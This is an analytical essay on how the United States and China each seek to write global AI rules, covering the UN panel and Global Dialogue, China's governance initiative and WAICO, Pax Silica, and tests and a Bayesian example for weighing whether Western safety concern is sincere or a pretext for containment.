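Neither resolution is binding or covers military AI. Each country promoted its usual themes in its own resolution, and the other found the wording acceptable. Neither text is mainly about catastrophic risk, and China co-sponsored the American one, so that resolution is weak evidence that Washington was using fear of catastrophe to impose rules on China.

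### The American rejection of global governance

The Assembly created two permanent bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, which is supposed to publish a yearly report on AI's risks and opportunities without telling governments what to do. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments, companies and researchers. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first full meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027.

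In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. But the administration was open to some international work. A day earlier, Trump had proposed using AI to help verify compliance with the treaty banning biological weapons, and said he hoped the UN could play a constructive part.

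The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China and many American allies voted in favour. The American delegation called the panel an overreach, though the panel could not make rules and had two American members.

Kratsios took the same position after the September 2026 agreement with China. Stan reported him as saying that Washington was committed to dialogue on superintelligence, but that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States had also asked the G20, to which China belongs, not to govern AI.

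### A difficulty for the containment reading

The Trump administration's policy fits much better with a wish to keep American companies free of rules than with an attempt to use global AI rules to bind China. If the administration saw safety rules as a way to hold China back, it should have wanted at least some that applied to Chinese companies. It could, for example, have asked the UN to endorse strict testing of advanced models and then accused Beijing of resisting. Instead it voted against a panel that could only write reports.

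The difficulty is smaller for the Biden administration, which supported international work on AI safety while tightening the chip controls. But the rules it promoted at the UN were voluntary, and China co-sponsored them.

China replies that refusing UN rules lets American coalitions write the rules instead. Geopolitechs explains that Beijing wants the UN to have the central role and rules to rest on broad consensus rather than the preferences of a small group. If the UN writes no rules, countries will still need standards and conditions for the AI they buy, and the seller with the largest market will supply them. Washington would then be rejecting only the rules on which China has a vote. Some American statements support this argument, including Bessent's promise to roll out American values and the State Department's description of Pax Silica as an alternative to UN initiatives. MacCarthy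 and Schonander also mention a suggestion at a G7 meeting that a US-led coalition shape AI rules.

This is a good reply on claims 1 and 2, because it shows how a government can oppose global governance and still want to write the rules and exclude China from them. However, it does not defend claim 4. A coalition that sells American chips and models on American conditions does not need to warn of catastrophe, and its founders have barely done so.

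The UN was also about to do less than the reply implies. The panel and the Global Dialogue cannot issue binding rules, so American opposition did not block any regulation. China also has its own interest in favouring the UN, because developing countries hold most of the votes in the General Assembly and many of them share Beijing's view that rich countries have too much control over technology. Both China and the United States are entitled to prefer organisations where they expect to do well.

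Trump's "joint guardrails" would be awkward for both sides of this argument. China would help write any rules negotiated by "the two of us", so they would be an unlikely way to contain it. They would also leave out all other countries, including the developing countries in whose name Beijing defends the UN.

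## China's own effort to write AI rules

In July 2017, the Chinese government published a plan that included helping to write the rules for AI, four years before Gina Raimondo said that China must not write them. It has since repeated the aim in plans for technical standards, in principles addressed to the world and in the founding agreement of WAICO, its new international organisation for AI.

### Plans for rules and standards

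In its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), the State Council, China's cabinet, wrote that the main developed countries were building up their strength in core technology, talent and standards so that they could dominate a new round of international competition. It wanted China to do the same, and it encouraged Chinese AI companies to join or lead the writing of international standards so that Chinese products and services would go abroad with the standards. Six years later, a report by Lu Chuanying and his co-authors accused Washington of the same reasoning, that writing the rules would help win market share.

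The State Council also wanted China to play an active part in governing AI worldwide. It listed "robot alienation", which apparently means machines that no longer serve people, among the problems countries should study together. Chinese planners therefore mentioned something close to loss of control as early as 2017, though only in passing.

The national standardisation outline, which the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued in October 2021, is milder. It covers the whole economy and lists AI as a field for standards research, alongside quantum information and biotechnology. China's leaders wanted closer work on standards with Belt and Road countries and hoped that international standards bodies would open offices in China. They also set a target of adopting more than 85% of international standards as Chinese ones by 2025, which meant using many standards written largely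 by foreigners, not simply trying to replace them.

In 2024 China's industry ministry and three other agencies set a goal of helping to write more than 20 international AI standards by 2026. Like a count of proposals at the ITU, this target measures effort better than influence.

These plans provide evidence similar to that in the American speeches of 2021. They show that the Chinese government wants to shape the rules and expects its companies to profit. None of them is a plan to keep American companies out of other countries' markets.

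### The Global AI Governance Initiative, point by point

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls and two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. The initiative contains 11 proposals.

| Point | What China proposed | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI that serves people and helps with development, climate change and biodiversity | Development |
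| 2 | Sellers of AI respect the buyer's sovereignty and laws, and nobody uses AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in other countries | Sovereignty |
| 3 | Joint action against misuse by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals, and caution in military uses | Misuse |
| 4 | Equal rights to develop AI, open-source sharing, no exclusive groups and no technological barriers | US policy, development |
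| 5 | Testing according to risk, and AI that always stays under human control | Loss of control |
| 6 | Laws to protect privacy and data | Ordinary regulation |
| 7 | No bias or discrimination | Ordinary regulation |
| 8 | Ethical rules, reviews and accountability | Ordinary regulation |
| 9 | Wide participation, decisions by consensus and respect for national differences | Sovereignty |
| 10 | Use of AI itself to prevent AI risks | Risk in general |
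| 11 | A larger voice and more help for developing countries, and UN discussions about an international AI institution | Development |

Point 4 contains most of the response to American policy. In it, the Chinese government opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI, and objects to "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. Point 4 doesn't name the United States, but the wording closely fits the groups of democracies and the chip controls. If every country had followed it, the United States would have had to give up its main means of restraining Chinese AI. China would have had to change its conduct too, because in August 2023 it had begun requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking.

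The points on sovereignty would help both weak countries and repressive ones. A small state could cite point 2 against a foreign company that ignored its privacy law, while a government that censors the internet could cite it against a chatbot that answered questions about a massacre. The ban on interfering in other countries' "social systems" especially protects one-party rule. Michael Caster of the human rights group Article 19 makes a similar criticism of Chinese digital diplomacy in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS. He argues that China's idea of "cyber sovereignty" leaves governments largely free of international human rights law.

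Points 3 and 5 of Xi's initiative are about misuse and loss of control, and neither gives China an obvious advantage over the United States. Each government should be pleased if the other country's companies keep their systems under control. But the Chinese government did not mention biological weapons or say which test results should stop a release. The Bletchley Declaration, which China signed two weeks later, went further by warning of catastrophic harm. Still, the initiative contained more about control than the best-known American speeches about writing the rules did.

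### The 2025 Action Plan

On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, China issued a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. Most points are about spreading AI through digital infrastructure, data, open-source software and use in industry and public services. The Chinese government wanted countries to agree on standards through the ITU, ISO and IEC. It also backed the UN's plans for a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue.

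Beijing emphasized development and Washington emphasized winning, but one of Beijing's 13 points covers safety. It proposes risk assessments, testing, shared information about threats and a way to respond to emergencies. These measures could all help with a catastrophe, but the point does not single out loss of control.

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Foreign Ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

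### How WAICO works

Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, lists 37 signatories by early August: 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The number had risen to 38 by November, when China's legislature ratified the agreement, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026), which draws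 on a Foreign Ministry briefing.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, goes through the agreement article by article. Any state can apply to join WAICO, whatever its political system or AI laws, but a Council of the member states has to approve the application. The Council makes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out.

The Council can take decisions only if at least two-thirds of the members attend. They first try to reach consensus and, if that fails, a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough. If all 38 signatories ratified, 26 would have to attend, and if all 26 voted, 18 could carry a decision. Magliveras describes no veto for China or anyone else. This makes the organization easier to join than the Council of Europe's AI treaty, where any one party can keep an outside country out. It also means China could lose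 a vote, although members that depend on Chinese loans or technology may be reluctant to oppose it.

WAICO can start work once three countries have ratified the agreement. Magliveras is right to worry that the first few members could then choose the chairperson and adopt the rules of procedure and the financial regulations before most signatories had a vote. He also warns that two members could hold a meeting and one vote might settle the matter, but this could happen only if the other member abstained, because one vote out of two falls short of the required two-thirds.

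Russia's government accepted the agreement by decree on 26 November 2026, according to Klerk's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). The article gives the same date for the agreement taking effect, so it is unclear whether a third country had ratified it by then.

WAICO's members will pay yearly contributions on a scale based on countries' classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. The Council can take members' economic development and ability to pay into account. WAICO may also earn revenue from joint projects. It can accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. A Chinese AI company could therefore help fund a body that works on the standards its own products have to meet.

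WAICO's tasks under the agreement include matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, training people, and supporting open-source development. WAICO is also supposed to "align and coordinate" members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Its tasks do not include inspecting models or punishing members. Magliveras thinks it could still produce legally binding principles without a new treaty. If it did, a country that joined for the training might be bound by rules it had voted against.

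Members and officials describe the organisation according to what they want from it. In November Guo Jiakun, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson, spoke of practical cooperation and helping the Global South to build its capacity, Mchunu reported. In RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), the telecommunications authorities of several former Soviet countries put harmonising technical standards first among the organisation's functions. Dmitry Grigorenko, a Russian deputy prime minister, expected membership to help promote Russian technology in foreign markets, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* (2026). The US Commerce Department gives much the same reason for exporting American AI.

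### The Chinese and American bids compared

| | China's initiative, Action Plan and WAICO | The US AI Action Plan, export programme and Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Any state can apply to WAICO, and the members decide | Governments join a US-led coalition by signing its declaration |
| The UN | China supports a central role for the UN, but built its own organisation outside it | Washington rejects global governance and voted against the UN panel's appointments |
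| Technology on offer | Training, cooperation centres, a weather-warning system and models that anyone can download | Complete packages of American AI, public finance and advanced chips |
| Conditions | No announced ban on using American technology | Security terms, and limits on Chinese suppliers and partners |
| Catastrophic risk | General promises of safety and human control | Absent from the coalition's main texts, but present in domestic testing plans and talks with China |

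China's bid is formally more open, although its critics doubt how much this matters. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina's forum that WAICO was a deliberate counterweight to bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI. She thought its offer was better than those of earlier technology organisations China had tried to found, but she would not believe it was gaining real support until a broader range of countries joined. By November, no G7 country had joined.

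China uses the UN less consistently than its speeches suggest. In the 2023 initiative, it supported discussing an international AI institution within the UN framework, but three years later it founded an independent organisation in Shanghai. The Chinese business magazine Caixin described this as a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

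The founding agreement commits WAICO to working towards convergence with the UN's process. According to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, Guterres called the organisation a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, so he evidently did not treat it as an attack on the UN's process. Even so, China started with willing partners instead of waiting for everybody to agree, much as the founders of Western groups had.

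China's offers of technology are more modest than America's and easier to accept. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, AI cooperation centres with six regional and international groups, and help for 30 countries to use an AI weather-warning system called MAZU, according to China Today's *From solo to symphony* (2026). In the CEIAS collection, the research fellow Veronika Blablová says WAICO mostly brings together work that China already did with individual countries. She adds that it could still open channels for Chinese AI and give Beijing a standing group of supporters at the UN.

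Chinese open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves, are probably the stronger offer. A ministry can adapt such a model and keep using it even if relations with Beijing worsen, which it cannot do with a model that an American company runs in the cloud. The economist Alicia García Herrero told CEIAS that China wanted these models to become the world's default, but that giving them away made it hard for their developers to earn money. If so, China may be gaining influence in a way that hurts the companies that provide it.

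Neither the Western nor the Chinese bid to write AI rules is impressive on catastrophic risk. One of WAICO's purposes is to address AI risks collectively and promote safe and trustworthy AI, but its agreement covers only civilian uses, not weapons. TRT World reported, though, that China has called for meaningful human control over weapons systems in a document on international security. Studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones, and Blablová thinks WAICO could make the world safer by encouraging better tests of civilian AI.

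### The case for a mirror image

In May 2026, Wong and Fedasiuk warned American readers that China's rules would help Chinese companies at the expense of American ones, a warning that closely resembles the Chinese complaint about Washington. They add that China wins support in developing countries by presenting itself as a provider of public goods, and that Beijing benefits diplomatically even if much of its engagement is for show.

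Their most specific evidence is an AI safety benchmark published by a government think tank in Beijing. It tests, among other things, how models handle "sensitive politics" such as territorial sovereignty. If another country adopted the benchmark for public purchasing, a Chinese model trained to repeat Beijing's position on Taiwan would pass, while an American company would have to change its model's answers or lose the sale. Wong and Fedasiuk do not show that any country has done this, but it would be an effective way to turn a Chinese political preference into a market advantage.

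These preferences could also spread without any formal rule. Blablová expects norms to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents, and Schaefer sees WAICO as a way to move developing countries onto Chinese technology. American officials hope to achieve the same lock-in with their own technology packages. Both governments describe the result as sovereignty for the buyer.

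Wong and Fedasiuk conclude that the United States should take part in international AI governance so that China does not shape it alone. Chinese planners reasoned similarly in 2017, when they saw developed countries strengthening their position in standards.

### The case for a difference

Defenders of WAICO point out that its members do not have to leave other groups. In Global Times' *Beyond competition* (2026), Josef Gregory Mahoney, a professor at East China Normal University, says it rejects "technological barriers and zero-sum games". Kazakhstan joined while belonging to Pax Silica, but American officials drafted a letter objecting to such double membership. The United States could apply to WAICO, while China could not realistically join Pax Silica, which is designed to reduce dependence on Chinese supplies.

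China also has less power to shut others out of AI. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* cites analysts who told Reuters that power over AI depends on chips, the ability to train models, access to finished models and influence over standards, and that the United States still dominated much of this. Washington can stop a Taiwanese factory from making chips for Huawei, but Beijing cannot stop it from making them for an American company. A country that uses both Chinese and American models therefore has less to fear from Beijing than from Washington.

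On present evidence, this difference in conduct makes China's rule-writing less coercive than America's, but we can infer less from it about how China would act with more power. China controls the refining of many minerals and has used that control in trade disputes. Its invitation to all states also carries little risk while most rich democracies don't want to join. If the United States and its allies applied in large numbers and began to outvote China's friends, Beijing would have more reason to restrict membership.

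WAICO's open membership does not give every member an equal part in writing the rules. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, notes that Chinese officials promise to respect different models of governance, but she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to build its own language model. Even if WAICO welcomes a wide range of political systems, it may be unable to accommodate disagreement with China, its host.

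### Possible limits on Chinese models

The strongest argument for a difference would weaken if China restricted access to its open-source models. Media reports that Arcesati mentioned in July 2026 suggest it might. In DigiChina's forum, Schaefer gave two reasons why Chinese developers might stop releasing their best work openly. Training is expensive, so they need paying customers, and more powerful models are more dangerous to release.

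But in the same month, Xi reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI. Schaefer took this to mean that China was not ready to abandon open source, and expected more testing before release and tighter rules on what companies could publish. The reports therefore describe a policy that Beijing may be considering, not an existing export control.

If such limits stopped any company from releasing a model that helped users make biological weapons, they would protect Chinese citizens as well as foreigners. They would look more like an attempt to keep an advantage if they let Chinese companies use the same model freely but denied it to foreign ones. Washington's June order on Claude treated foreigners and Americans differently in this way, though its stated concern was security.

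### What the symmetry proves

The Chinese complaint is that Western governments want to write the rules for AI and are wrong to want this. China's own plans weaken the moral part of the complaint. The State Council tells Chinese companies to lead international standards to increase their sales abroad, so it cannot consistently treat the same ambition as improper in Americans.

China's plans to write AI rules do not disprove its claim that the West wants to write them. Raimondo, Bessent and the AI Action Plan all stated that ambition, whatever Beijing wrote in 2017. China and the West can each truthfully accuse the other of trying to set the rules. American officials who answer Chinese criticism by pointing to WAICO are changing the subject, unless the criticism was that only the West behaves this way.

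Some of the moral complaint is still valid too, because it concerns the means as well as the ambition. A Chinese scholar can accept that every large country wants influence over AI rules and still object to the chip controls or the draft letter. China's own restrictions on mineral exports weaken that objection, but they don't make every American measure fair. Countries that write few of the rules are in a better position to complain about both powers.

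## How to tell rule-setting ambition from concern about catastrophic risk

American and Chinese officials both want to write rules for AI, so that ambition alone doesn't show whether they also fear a catastrophe. Their statements of concern are not much better evidence, because an official using safety as a pretext would say the same things. It is more useful to look at whom a proposal binds, whom it lets in and what its author gives up. Six tests can help, although each is sometimes wrong.

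### Six tests and how they mislead

The first test is whether a rule binds those who wrote it. Someone who fears dangerous models should fear them wherever they are built, and American companies have built most of the strongest models. In September 2026 Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, demanded that the United States show that safety rules were "equally effective for its own model companies", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). It said the two countries could have substantive discussions only after that.

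A rule can bind every country and still favour the one that wrote it. A freeze on the most advanced models, for example, would apply equally to all countries but keep whoever was ahead in the lead. A government can also bind its own companies for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. China's first AI regulations made Chinese companies evaluate their recommendation algorithms, but Sheehan found that the goal was to stop content that was politically sensitive or infringed citizens' rights.

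Another test is whether those writing the rules include the rival whose systems matter. A group that wants to prevent an AI catastrophe can leave out most countries, but not easily the United States or China. However, a country may be absent for several reasons. When the network of AI safety institutes met without China in November 2024, observers wondered whether Beijing had been slow to create an institute, whether the organisers wanted only like-minded partners, or whether Chinese officials feared the embarrassment of creating one and not being invited. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists these explanations without choosing one, and adds that individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings.

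Attending a summit can also be a misleading sign of concern about catastrophic risk. Chinese officials have often worried that other countries would exclude them from international governance. Sheehan points out that signing the Bletchley Declaration was a way to stay involved, whether or not they shared the concerns in it.

Officials can define a rule by the hazard it addresses or by the nationality of the people it covers. If they are worried about models that help someone make a biological weapon, they should write a rule about that ability and apply it equally to careless laboratories in California and Shanghai. But nationality is part of the hazard when officials fear that a hostile army will use AI that works as intended. A rule can also target a country without naming it. According to the Associated Press, Chinese companies are seeking wide adoption of their open-source models, while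 most of the leading American models are closed. A strict rule on models that anyone can download could therefore fall mainly on Chinese companies.

It also matters whether the rule's author gives something up. Economists call an act a costly signal if someone insincere would be unlikely to do it. A government that delays its own country's best product to test it gives better evidence of concern than one that signs a declaration. However, governments also make sacrifices for containment. The chip controls have lost American companies sales, which shows that Washington takes the controls seriously but doesn't show what it wants from them. It helps to ask whether the sacrifice would still make sense if the rival did not exist, as testing a model at home would but refusing to sell China a chip would not.

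Another test is whether the aim survives when concern about risk fades. If officials stop talking about catastrophe but keep trying to write the rules, something else must be driving them. Their earlier concern may still have been sincere, because a person can have two reasons for doing something and lose one. The officials themselves may also have changed after an election.

The last test is whether people without a stake in the author's success reach the same finding. Nobody in this dispute is perfectly neutral, but Chinese scientists have no obvious reason to help an American plan to restrain China. Andrew Yao and another leading Chinese computer scientist, Ya-Qin Zhang, served as senior advisers to the international scientific report on AI safety that Britain commissioned and Yoshua Bengio led. To support her warnings about cyberattacks and biology, Xiao cites a later report led by Bengio,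 with more than 100 expert authors.

This test assesses the hazard and can't show that a policy is justified. Yao agrees that advanced AI could be dangerous, but that doesn't justify the chip controls. Scientists also read one another's work, so ten signatures on a statement don't amount to ten independent findings. They have interests of their own, too. In July 2024 Shanghai AI Laboratory and a group of policy advisers proposed that governments pay for AI safety research as a global public good. The laboratory does a lot of this research and might expect some of the money.

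### Eight cases

The table applies the tests to six cases from the American and allied side or from joint talks, and two from the Chinese side. In each column, "yes" points towards concern about risk. The entries are judgements, and some could reasonably be different.

| Case | Binds its author? | Admits the rival? | Follows the hazard? | Costs its author? | Faded when American concern did? | Do outsiders find the same danger? |
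|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Equally, but barely | Yes | Yes | A political row in Britain | Yes, later summit texts dropped the subject | Yes |
| Network of safety institutes, 2024 | Guidance only | No | In its methods, not its membership | Little | Partly, it dropped the word "safety" but kept testing | Yes |
| US chip controls, from 2022 | No | No, the rival is the target | No | Yes, lost sales | Mostly not | Not as a reason for the controls |
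| Pax Silica, 2025 | Hardly | No | No | Little | No, it began afterwards | It names no such danger |
| American campaigns for the top ITU post, 2022 and 2026 | Does not apply | Yes, China votes | Does not apply | Little | No | Does not apply |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Equally, but barely | Yes | Yes | Not yet | Roughly, it resumed after a new danger appeared | Yes |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Equally, but not legally | Yes | In two of its 11 points | Not so far | Does not apply | Yes, on human control |
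| WAICO, 2026 | Possibly, China has no veto | The US could apply | Only in general terms | Some training and money | Does not apply | It names no specific danger |

The Bletchley Declaration and the 2026 dialogue come closest to what a government worried about catastrophe would do, but they require very little. None of the eight cases combines equal treatment of the rival with a serious sacrifice by the side writing the rules, which would be the most convincing evidence of concern.

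Pax Silica does badly on nearly every question. But its founders hardly mentioned catastrophe, so it is a poor example of risk reduction rather than a case of using risk as a pretext. The same is true of the contest over UN posts, in which China also competes. Bloomberg's *China Pushes to Fill Trump’s Void Across Range of UN Activities* counts 1,641 Chinese personnel in the UN system, a third more than before the pandemic. Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, told a defence conference "I don't want to see UN Beijing," and said that somebody else would invent the UN if the United States left it.

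The network of safety institutes is a more serious candidate, because its founders did claim a safety purpose and left China out. They said in their mission statement that they wanted to encourage a common approach to AI safety "globally" (*The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, published by Canada's industry department, ISED). IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* listed, as one of the network's challenges, that the United States and its allies might be reluctant to include the Chinese government.

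China's absence mainly deprives it of a say. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the ten members, still without China, met in Seoul in July 2026 as they completed a first guide to good practice in testing, which they put online. A tester in Shanghai can therefore use it. Canada's institute argued for being as open as possible about methods while withholding test material on weapons and cyberattacks. A group that mainly wanted to keep China behind would have had little reason to publish the guide, but a group would have had reason to if it wanted its own methods to become everybody's standard.

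The test of time cannot yet be applied to the two Chinese cases, because official Chinese concern about AI risk has grown since 2023. But we can still check whether the ambition or the concern came first. The State Council wanted to help write the world's AI rules in 2017, when it mentioned something like loss of control only in passing. The first hint Sheehan found in Chinese policy of concern about the most advanced AI came in September 2021, when a science ministry committee said AI should always remain under human control. Antony Blinken and his colleagues also announced their ambition well before American officials began to warn regularly of catastrophe. Both governments wanted to write rules before they showed this concern, so it cannot be the original cause of their ambition.

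### When Washington talked less about risk

The US government became less concerned about catastrophic AI risk when Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden in January 2025, so the transition can help test whether American rule-setting rested on that concern. If it did, the rule-setting should have weakened too.

Concern about catastrophic risk weakened at the top of the US government. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked a 2023 order that required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government. Three weeks later, JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that Howard Lutnick, announcing the American institute's new name in June, complained that officials had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He was accusing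 American officials of using security as a pretext against American companies.

The ambition stayed as strong under Trump. The White House wanted the world to adopt American standards, founded a new coalition to help, and backed an American for a second term at the International Telecommunication Union. It loosened some chip controls but kept the strictest. But Trump's officials wanted other countries to regulate less, whereas Biden's had wanted common safety tests.

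Some government work on catastrophic risk also continued, even as leading officials talked about it less. Lutnick told the renamed centre, CAISI, to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. FedScoop judged its main role to be "more or less the same" as before. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces the testing process to the Biden administration. The experiment therefore reflects a change in what leading officials said and wanted more than a change in what government testers did.

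In 2026 the concern partly returned. The immediate cause was the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to find and exploit software flaws. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Trump instead signed a much weaker order on 2 June. It asked developers to let the government examine powerful models for up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, before giving them to other trusted partners. It also set up a classified process for measuring the models' cyberattack abilities.

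All of this was voluntary. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by attributing American leadership partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". CSIS doubted that the order would change much, since the main developers already had testing agreements with CAISI. If the test is whether a government binds its own companies, the order is weak evidence of concern about catastrophic risk.

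Trump's statements were less consistent than his order. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reported that in September he called the idea of AI taking over "a hoax" and said that critics of AI were helping others who wanted to stop it, who "could also be China". DNA's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reported that before meeting Xi Jinping that month, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is". At the meeting, in the White House, Xi called for AI to remain under human control. In November Trump told CBS that he did not "mind guardrails", provided they did not put the United States "in a deep second position" behind China. His party had just lost the midterm elections, and he said he was ready to work with Democrats on the subject, so he may have changed his position as much because of voters as because of any new view of the danger.

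Western ambition to write global AI rules stayed high while official concern about catastrophic risk fell and then partly recovered, so the ambition does not depend on the concern. This supports the claim that the West wants to write the rules and, where chips and supply chains are involved, to do so at China's expense. It also rules out the defense that Washington's policies exist only because AI is dangerous.

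Trump's officials kept restricting chips and building coalitions without using safety as cover, which weakens the claim that safety is a pretext. The partial return of concern also weakens it, because that concern followed a new American model and led to a request to American companies. Trump's suspicion that the warnings might benefit China closely resembles the Chinese suspicion that such warnings serve American containment.

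The change from Biden to Trump has obvious faults as an experiment. The president, his party and his advisers all changed together. The technology and the competition also changed, with DeepSeek releasing a strong model the month Trump took office. A Chinese critic could also argue that Biden needed safety talk to persuade allies, while Trump preferred tariffs. That is possible, but Biden's officials openly told allies that they wanted to keep China from writing the rules.

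### A Bayesian example

People arguing about motive often misjudge how much a piece of evidence should change their minds. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds on a theory are the old odds multiplied by a ratio. That ratio is the estimated probability of the evidence if the theory is true, divided by its estimated probability if the theory is false.

The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose a reader thinks Western safety talk is equally likely to be sincere or a pretext, and then learns three things.

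| Evidence | How likely if pretext | How likely if sincere | Probability of pretext afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 50% |
| The US says it wants to write the rules | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |
| A Western government invites China to a safety summit | 0.3 | 0.7 | 31% |
| Western governments leave China out of a safety network | 0.8 | 0.5 | 42% |

The statement has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 divided by 0.90, or about 1.06, which raises even odds of pretext to 1.06 to 1, or 51%. It is almost no evidence of pretext because a sincere government would very probably make it too. The invitation has a ratio of about 0.43, which lowers the odds to 0.45 to 1. The exclusion has a ratio of 1.6, which raises them to 0.72 to 1, or 42%.

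This is why long lists of American quotations prove less than they seem to. Treating ten such statements as separate pieces of evidence would raise an estimate from 50% to 63%. But the rule allows multiplication only if each item adds something the others did not already imply, and these speakers worked for the same governments and often repeated one another, sometimes at the same conference.

The result is sensitive to other inputs. A reader who starts at 80% ends at 74%, and one who starts at 20% ends at 15%, so these three facts leave the two readers about as far apart as they began. Another reader might think a cynical government would like China's signature, and so raise the chance of an invitation under the pretext theory from 0.3 to 0.5, which makes the final figure 55% instead of 42%. If a reader instead thinks secrecy would lead even sincere governments to exclude China three times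 in four, the final figure falls to 33%.

The American statements would matter only under a much stronger assumption. If sincere governments said they wanted to write the rules just 45% of the time, the final figure would be 59%. A rate that low is hard to believe, because governments on both sides readily say this about trade as well as AI.

People who disagree about whether concern about catastrophic risk is a pretext should therefore argue about the invitation and the exclusion. For example, they could look for internal memos, which would be better evidence than speeches, on who decided the network's membership and whether anyone proposed a way to include Chinese testers in the less sensitive work.

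### Why both can be true

Asking whether Western concern about catastrophic risk is sincere or a pretext for setting rules treats the West as a single actor. Britain invited China to the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, while the United States hosted the meeting that launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes a year later. Even within one government, people want different things from the same policy.

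The June 2026 order is a well-documented case. CSIS thinks the cut from 90 days to 30 was probably a compromise between officials worried about national security and others who feared regulation would harm innovation and the American lead over China. A source told Axios that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump from outside the White House, secured the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it compulsory. The officials who wanted longer tests may have been entirely sincere, even if a colleague wanted to use the same tests to promote American products.

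China's government is also divided. Sheehan reported in 2024 that several parts of the state were competing to lead on AI governance. Officials and their advisers often repeat a Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, and supporters of faster AI and supporters of safer AI can both cite it. In one week of September 2026, the minister of state security warned that foreigners could use leading American models as weapons, while Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a conference in Beijing that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI.

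A single official can want to set global AI rules and also worry about catastrophic risk. Scott Bessent promised to spread American values through AI, and he worked to set up a channel for warning Beijing about accidents.

Suppose the example now has three theories, each with a starting probability of one third: pure pretext, pure sincerity and a mixture. A government with mixed motives would almost certainly say that it wanted to write the rules (0.95). It would probably invite China to a summit because some officials wanted it there (0.6), and probably keep it out of the testing network because others did not trust it (0.8). The probability of the mixture then rises to about 46%, higher than that of either other theory. These figures are invented, like the others in the example, but the reasoning behind the result is sound, because a government with several motives is more likely to invite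 China and then exclude it than a government with only one.

### A self-interested speaker can be right

Even if someone proved that an American official raised AI safety only to hold China back, it would not follow that AI is safe. Rejecting a claim because of its source is called the genetic fallacy. People who hold the strongest form of the containment reading commit it when they conclude from a speaker's motive that the danger is imaginary.

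A case from September 2026 shows the difference. An American security firm found AI vulnerabilities in WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payments app. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told the Associated Press that the discovery was causing concern in China. A security firm profits from finding flaws, and an American one may be especially pleased to find them in a Chinese product. But Chinese engineers can examine the code, and if the flaws are there, the firm's motives don't matter to people who keep money in the app.

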